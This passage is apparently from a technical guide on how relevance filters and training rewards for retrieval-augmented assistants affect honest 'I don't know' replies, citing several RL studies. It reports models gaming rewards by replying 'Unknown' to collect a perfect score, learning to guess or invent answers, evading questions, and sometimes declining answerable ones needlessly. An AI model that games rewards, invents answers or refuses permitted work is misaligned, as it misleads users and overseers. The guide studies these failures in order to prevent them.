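Declining is the correct response to an unanswerable question, so p, the probability that a response is correct, is 0.9. Rautenberg and Schippkus tested their results with a simulated judge that accepted 75% of correct responses (a = 0.75) and 25% of wrong ones (b = 0.25). With those rates, only 3.6% of the accepted responses would be wrong. A relevance judge that fails every non-answer never accepts the correct response (a = 0), so everything it accepts is wrong. Their method of taking a majority vote among several judges wouldn't help, because judges that follow the same rule would all reject the honest reply.

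Real attempts are rarely independent. The LangChain tutorial sets the model's randomness to zero, so a second attempt from the same passages may produce nearly the same text. Some questions are also more likely than others to lead the assistant to invent an answer. Suppose it never invented answers to half of the unanswerable questions and did so 20% of the time on the other half. The average chance of an invented answer would still be 10% on the first attempt, but it would be 34% instead of 41% within five attempts, and 45% instead of 65% within ten.

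A retry prompt could instead raise the chance that the model invents an answer. Adobe's guardrails guide describes an optional message to steer the model after a reply fails a check, with the example "Provide a definitive answer based on the available data." That instruction is useful when a model has hedged needlessly, but it also pressures a model to answer when it was right to decline. If the prompt raised the chance of an invented answer to 30% on each retry, the chance of getting one within five attempts would be 78%.

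**Choosing the best of several replies** has the same effect. If the software generates five replies and keeps the one with the highest relevance score, an invented answer will outscore any number of abstentions, so the chance of showing one is again 41%. But the user still sees an honest reply if all five decline. *Grounding and Evaluation for Large Language Models* (2024) describes keeping the reply with the highest grounding score instead. This is safer for unanswerable questions, but it can favour needless abstentions on answerable ones. Under a rubric like the TruLens one, "I found nothing" gets full marks for groundedness, so it could tie with a correct answer or beat one that contains a small unsupported detail.

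### A safer order of checks

The solution is to identify non-answers before any relevance score can reject them. Barking Iguana's *Measuring Hallucination in a RAG System*, a blog post about diagnosing errors offline, similarly checks whether the search found the answer, then whether the model abstained, and only then whether the reply was faithful. However, it checks for abstention only when the search has failed. If the right passage was there and the model declined anyway, the reply could go on to pass as faithful. A live system should look for abstentions in both cases, in this order:

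1. **Detect whether the reply declines**, using a detector tested on the assistant's own wording.
2. **If it declines, check whether the retrieved passages contain an answer.** If they do, ask for one new reply and direct the model to the relevant passage.
3. **If they don't, search again.** Reword the search query, but keep the user's question unchanged. Write a new reply only if the new passages seem to contain an answer.
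4. **Stop after a fixed number of searches** and show the non-answer, provided that it names what is missing and the passages support anything else it states.
5. **If the reply answers the question, check groundedness first and relevance second.**
6. **Log every reply that the software blocks or replaces.**

Searching again is worthwhile because many abstentions result from a poor search. It is also safer than repeatedly asking the model for a different answer, because the new answer depends on new evidence. The Danish encyclopedia study recommended a second search when the first finds nothing.

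The check at step 3 limits the selection effect. Without it, every extra search would give the model another chance to produce a made-up answer. The check can still fail, because even the best labeller in the sufficient-context tests marked about 8% of insufficient passages as sufficient.

Searches can be limited with little loss of accuracy. *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* allowed OpenAI's o4-mini between 0 and 19 searches per question. Accuracy on answerable questions rose sharply with the first search and levelled off at around seven, while the model correctly abstained less and less often. Two or three extra searches therefore seem a reasonable limit for a handbook, though o4-mini decided for itself when to search, and newer models may behave differently.

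Each retry should start from the original question and the new passages, without the rejected draft. *SoK* (2026), a survey of systems that search in several rounds, warns that a made-up claim in one round can become context for the next and reinforce itself.

The groundedness check at step 5 has to compare the reply's claims with the source text, not just confirm that the reply has sources. In *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026), two commercial systems each answered 3,000 questions. Outside a set of deliberate knowledge gaps, they gave 64 and 70 wrong answers. Nearly all of these came with retrieved evidence, but the evidence mostly didn't settle the question. One of the systems also cited sources in 11% of its abstentions. The study treats these abstentions as over-caution, and they are good candidates for the new reply at step 2.

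If only part of an answer lacks support, deleting that part may work better than having a model rewrite it. *Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) tested both on 916 answers, and all three of its judges found more hallucination after rewriting than after deletion. One judge labelled 65.2% of the rewritten answers hallucinatory and another 97.7%, so the ranking is more reliable than the rates. Deletion can leave a gap. If an answer about mileage no longer mentions electric cars, for example, the software should add a sentence saying that the handbook doesn't cover them.

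With this order, the relevance filter can still block evasive replies. "Travel costs vary, and the company reviews them often" doesn't decline to answer, so it goes to step 5, where a low relevance score can rightly block it. The main weakness is that an evasive reply may get through by imitating an abstention. Requiring the reply to name the missing information stops the vaguest imitations, and the check at step 2 should catch many replies that abstain needlessly.

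The log should contain the question, the passages, the original reply, both scores and the reason for the decision. AWS's *GuardrailContextualGroundingFilter* lists the score, the threshold and the action taken among the values Bedrock returns. AWS's *Create your guardrail* warns that blocked content can appear as plain text in the service's logs. The plain text helps the team find honest replies that the filter blocked, but employees ask a handbook assistant about illness, pay and grievances, so the team should restrict who can read the logs and delete old entries. Somebody should read a sample of the blocked replies every week and count the honest non-answers. If the count exceeds the team's limit, the team can switch the relevance filter to detect mode while it fixes the problem, and leave the grounding filter on.

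## Using relevance scores in training

If a relevance filter hides honest replies, users see them again once the team switches it off. Training with the same score changes the model itself, so the model may keep inventing answers long after the team stops using the score.

### How a score becomes a training signal

In reinforcement learning, the model answers a question, software gives the reply a reward, and training makes high-reward replies more likely. GRPO, a common method, has the model write several replies to each question and compares each reward with the group's average. In its simplest form:

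$$A_i = r_i - \bar{r}$$

Here r_i is the reward for reply i and r̄ is the group's average reward. Training makes a reply more likely if its advantage, A_i, is positive and less likely if it is negative.

Suppose the handbook assistant writes four replies to the question about parental leave for contractors, which the handbook doesn't cover. Three honestly abstain and one invents a figure.

| Reward | Each honest abstention: reward | Invention: reward | Each honest abstention: advantage | Invention: advantage |
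|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance score | 0 | 0.90 | −0.23 | +0.68 |
| 1 for a correct answer, 0 for anything else | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 for a right answer, 0 for declining, −1 for a wrong answer | 0 | −1 | +0.25 | −0.75 |
| 1 for declining when the sources lack the answer | 1 | 0 | +0.25 | −0.75 |

The relevance score trains the model to invent answers, even though it correctly declined in three of its four replies. A reward for correct answers doesn't favour either kind of reply here. If all four replies were abstentions, they would get the same reward and the model wouldn't change, so the relevance score encourages invention only if the model already invents answers occasionally. Even with a 10% chance of an invention in each reply, 57% of groups of eight replies would contain at least one.

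Teams can also use relevance scores to choose examples for fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate the selected replies. If a team keeps only replies that score above 0.7, and the scorer gives every non-answer a zero, the training set will contain no abstentions.

### No direct test of a relevance reward

No published experiment seems to have trained a model on an answer-relevance score and reported whether honest abstention fell. *R3-RAG* (2025) has a "relevance" reward, but it rewards finding relevant documents, and *CTRL-RAG* (2026) describes the usual rewards for RAG models as correctness and citation. The case against relevance rewards is therefore based on how training works and on experiments with similar rewards.

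In *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3.1 8B to write long factual answers, rewarding it for the share of claims that a web search supported. In early experiments, the model learned to evade questions. When asked who Leon Wildes was, it wrote that he was an immigration attorney and that details of his work were not readily available, then changed the subject to immigration law and gave many correct facts about it.

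A judge rewarded relevance by comparing each reply with one from the original model and giving a bonus of 0.1 if the new reply was better. A separate judge preferred the trained model's answers to the original's 54.4% of the time with the bonus, but only 43.5% of the time without it. The share of supported claims barely changed, at 68.1% with the bonus and 69.7% without it. This is good evidence that a relevance reward can prevent evasion, at least as a small addition to a check on facts.

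Chen and colleagues did not report abstention rates, but their formula gives little reward for abstaining. The main part of the reward is F ÷ (T + 1), where F is the number of supported claims and T is the total number of claims. "I don't know" presumably contains no factual claims, so it scores 0 on this part and can get at most the 0.1 bonus. A reply with five true claims and five false ones scores 0.45 on the same part.

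### Rewarding correct answers alone

Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, trained four small models on about 40,000 solvable maths problems. The models received a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, and every prompt invited them to reply "I don't know" if they didn't know. After training, all four refused fewer unanswerable problems. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct refused 30% of one set of unanswerable problems before training and 8% afterwards.

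Guessing carried no penalty, as in tests that count only right answers. The models presumably learned to guess while training on solvable problems and then guessed at unanswerable ones too. A relevance reward that gives "I don't know" a zero would also train models to guess and, on unanswerable questions, would reward an invented answer more than an honest refusal.

Shi and colleagues then replaced 10% of the problems with unanswerable versions and rewarded "I don't know" on those. The same Qwen model declined 85% of the unanswerable maths problems. All its training problems were mathematical, but it also declined 99% of a set of unanswerable factual questions, up from 9% with ordinary training. Accuracy on solvable problems mostly fell by 5 points or less, but it fell by up to 10 on a set of 40 competition problems.

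The 99% figure calls for caution because all the answerable test questions were mathematical, so the study didn't test whether the model had also begun to decline factual questions it could answer. The right share of unanswerable examples also varied. A 1.5-billion-parameter model learned almost nothing from a 10% share but declined about 90% of unanswerable questions with a 30% share. Llama 3.1 8B's average accuracy on solvable problems was 0.25 with a 50% share, compared with 0.36 with none. About 13% of the altered problems failed a manual check, so training may sometimes have rewarded the models for declining problems they could have solved.

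### Three-way rewards

*TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared two rewards. One gave +1 for a correct answer and −1 for anything else, including "I don't know". The other gave +1 for a correct answer, 0 for declining to answer and −1 for a wrong answer. The table shows average results for Llama 3.1 8B with retrieved documents on four sets of factual questions. The last column shows the share of responses that were neither right nor wrong.

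| Training | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.7% | 54.1% | 8.2% |
| Two-way reward | 52.2% | 47.7% | 0.1% |
| Three-way reward | 44.4% | 18.8% | 36.8% |

Training with the two-way reward almost eliminated abstention. With the three-way reward, the model lost about one right answer for every four wrong ones it avoided, which most employers would probably accept from a handbook assistant. But some of its abstentions were needless. On MuSiQue, the hardest of the four sets, it declined 69% of the questions and got 15.0% right, compared with 26.1% under the two-way reward.

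The three-way reward gives every abstention a 0, which can encourage or discourage abstaining depending on the other replies in the group. Abstaining becomes more likely when the others are all wrong, because 0 is then above the group's average, and less likely when most are right, because 0 is then below it. The model can therefore learn when to abstain without anyone labelling the questions, but grading its attempts still requires reference answers.

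Teams can also vary the penalty for errors. *Honesty over Accuracy* calls this Reinforced Hesitation and scores a right answer +1, declining 0 and a wrong answer −λ. The table shows results for a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on hard maths problems. The share of right answers with λ = 10 is calculated from the other two figures.

| Penalty, λ | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88.6% | 11.4% | Almost none |
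| 1 | 87.6% | 6.25% | About 6% |
| 10 | 62.9% | 2.75% | 34.4% |

A penalty of 1 removed almost half of the wrong answers and lost one right answer per 100 questions. Raising the penalty to 10 removed only 3.5 more wrong answers per 100 and lost about 25 right ones. On logic puzzles, a smaller model trained with a penalty of 20 ended up declining every question.

### When the size of a penalty disappears

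The usual form of GRPO divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He et al., 2026) shows that this can remove the effect of a penalty's size. In the earlier group of three abstentions and one invention, the advantages after division are +0.58 for each abstention and −1.73 for the invention, whether the penalty for the invention is 1 point or 9. The size of the penalty matters only in groups that contain at least three different rewards, and these were rare.

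This also means that partial credit won't fix a relevance reward, because which reply scores higher can matter more in training than the size of the gap. Suppose a more lenient scorer gives honest abstentions 0.80 and invented answers 0.90. After the scores are normalised, the push towards inventing answers is as strong as if the abstentions had scored 0.

He et al. removed the division, limited the largest penalties, and trained one model to follow a confidence target stated in the prompt. As the target rose from 0.1 to 0.9, the model's abstention rate rose from about 19% to 49%. Its accuracy when it answered rose from about 68% to 81%, still short of the 90% target. Terven et al. ran a similar experiment that tied the reward to the requested threshold, but the gain was too small to distinguish from chance.

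### When declining costs too little

A reward that favours abstention can also go wrong. In *Abstain-R1*, Liang, Zhai and Kang (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on a mix of about 70% answerable and 30% unanswerable questions. On an unanswerable question, the model earned 0.3 for declining and 1 if it also explained correctly what was missing. On an answerable question, it earned 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The researchers varied the penalty for declining an answerable question.

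| Version | Unanswerable: declined | Unanswerable: declined and explained the gap correctly | Answerable: right | Answerable: declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 9.4% | 0.6% | 48.8% | 18.8% |
| No penalty | 82.4% | 63.8% | 46.1% | 36.2% |
| Penalty of 0.5 | 63.9% | 50.4% | 57.1% | 22.8% |
| Penalty of 1 | 68.1% | 55.1% | 57.2% | 20.4% |
| Penalty of 1, no unanswerable training questions | 4.4% | 3.1% | 67.5% | 0.5% |

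The model was best at declining unanswerable questions, but worst at answering the answerable ones, when it was trained without a penalty. It gave the most correct answers when its training included no unanswerable questions, but then it hardly ever declined.

A short calculation shows why the penalty matters. Let q be the chance that a question is unanswerable, p the chance of getting it right if it is answerable, v the reward for a correct abstention and k the penalty for a needless one. Leaving aside a separate reward for correct formatting, declining pays when

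$$q\,v > (1-q)(p+k)$$

If p is 0.5 and the model can explain the gap (v = 1), declining has the higher expected score once the chance that the question is unanswerable passes 33% without a penalty, or 60% with a penalty of 1. If the model can only give a bare "I don't know" (v = 0.3), the 60% threshold rises to 83%. Rewarding a correct explanation more than a bare refusal therefore discourages vague abstentions.

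However, an earlier stage of fine-tuning on worked examples contributed more to the explanations than the reward did. When Liang and colleagues removed the reward, the rate of correct explanations fell from 55.1% to 50.2%. When they instead skipped the fine-tuning, the rate was 8.5%. A model apparently needs training on good explanations before a reward can do much to improve them.

### Giving up to collect the reward

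*On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports a clearer case of gaming. The models gave an answer and a confidence, c, between 0 and 1. The Brier score, a standard measure of how well confidence matches results, gives −(1 − c)² for a correct answer and −c² for a wrong one. A model can get the top score of 0 every time by replying "Unknown" with zero confidence, because that reply counts as wrong and −c² is then 0. When the Brier score was the only reward, accuracy fell to almost zero on all four sets of questions.

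Adding 1 point for a correct answer helps only if the confidence part doesn't have too much weight. With weight w, a model whose chance of being right is p, and which reports that chance honestly, earns on average:

$$p - w\,p(1-p)$$

With a weight of 1 this is p², which is never negative, so giving up never scores higher than answering. With a weight of 2 it is p(2p − 1), which is negative when p is between 0 and 0.5. The table gives the accuracy of a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model under each reward. HotpotQA questions come with source texts, and in the altered version Tan and colleagues removed two of these texts at random.

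| Reward | Easy maths (DeepMath) | HotpotQA | Altered HotpotQA: easy | Altered HotpotQA: hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 53.1% | 65.7% | 62.7% | 21.0% |
| Confidence weight of 1 | 51.1% | 65.0% | 63.2% | 20.3% |
| Confidence weight of 2 | 0.0% | 65.1% | 53.0% | 9.6% |

Some of the lost accuracy on the altered questions may reflect sensible caution, since a model that is probably wrong about a missing source should perhaps decline. Such caution does not justify the maths result, in which a model that could solve half of the easy problems stopped solving any. A relevance scorer that gave full marks to every "I don't know" would similarly encourage a model to stop answering, because declining would earn a guaranteed reward and answering would carry a risk.

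### A reward for the handbook assistant

A safer reward gives credit for declining to answer only when declining is right. The values below are a starting point. They combine features of these experiments, but none of the studies tested this exact combination.

| Reply | The retrieved passages contain the answer | They don't |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer from the passages | 1 | Not possible |
| Declines and names what is missing | −0.5 | 1 |
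| Declines without saying what is missing | −0.5 | 0.3 |
| Wrong or invented answer | −2 | −2 |

Assistants A, B and C would average 0.10, 0.70 and 0.34 if each named what was missing whenever it declined and the search had found every relevant page. An assistant that declined everything would average −0.20. Its average would rise above 0 if more than a third of the training questions were unanswerable, so the team should keep that share below a third. On answerable questions, a guess is worth making if it has more than a 50% chance of being right.

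The labels should be based on the retrieved passages, because the model isn't responsible for a page the search missed. *GRACE* (2026), which trains RAG models to abstain, divides its test questions this way. It also marks a reply wrong if it fails to signal that the evidence is insufficient, even when the model guesses the right answer from memory. For teams that have only reference answers, *TIAR* (2026) extends the three-way reward by discouraging abstention on questions the model usually gets right and encouraging it where attempts fail. The reported results come from a single training run.

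Relevance can still be useful as a small bonus for answers that have passed the check on facts. This rewards the model for staying on the subject without scoring an invented answer above an honest abstention. If a reward model supplies the bonus, the team should first check that it doesn't penalise hedges, because training could otherwise remove them.

The same principle applies to choosing examples for fine-tuning. In *Post-training an LLM for RAG?*, Finlayson, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) had a model write several replies to each question and kept the one that best matched the reference answer. If none matched, they kept a refusal the model had written. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model fine-tuned this way got 80.1% of its attempted answers right, compared with 75.2% after ordinary fine-tuning on human-written answers. The ratio of questions it wrongly declined to questions it answered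 correctly also fell slightly. For the 8-billion-parameter version, the accuracy gain was smaller, from 79.2% to 80.6%.

During training, the team should plot four rates on held-out questions: right answers and needless abstentions where the passages contain the answer, and correct abstentions and invented answers where they don't. If most questions are answerable, a combined figure can hide a collapse in correct abstentions. The rates can also swing widely before they settle. In the logic-puzzle experiments in *Honesty over Accuracy*, a model trained with a penalty of 10 declined 97% of the easy puzzles at step 80 but only about 10% by step 300, so a team that stopped at step 80 would have judged the reward a failure.

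Most of these experiments used models with 8 billion parameters or fewer, and many used maths problems or short factual questions, so larger models may respond differently. Small models can change with very little training. In *AbstentionOPSD*, Li and Gu (2026) gave Qwen3-4B ten updates on a single problem, which asked for the cost of a payphone call but left out the initial rate. They trained the model towards the replies it would give if a prompt told it to abstain on unanswerable questions. Its success rate on unanswerable questions in maths, history and science rose from 47.0% to 86.1%, while needless abstentions rose from 0% to 3.2% and accuracy on answerable questions fell from 90.6% to 87.1%. The gain disappeared when they trained on the same problem with the missing rate restored.

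Putting the instruction in the prompt, with no training, raised the success rate to 74.8% and left accuracy on answerable questions almost unchanged at 90.3%. A team should try this first, since a bad prompt takes only a minute to undo.
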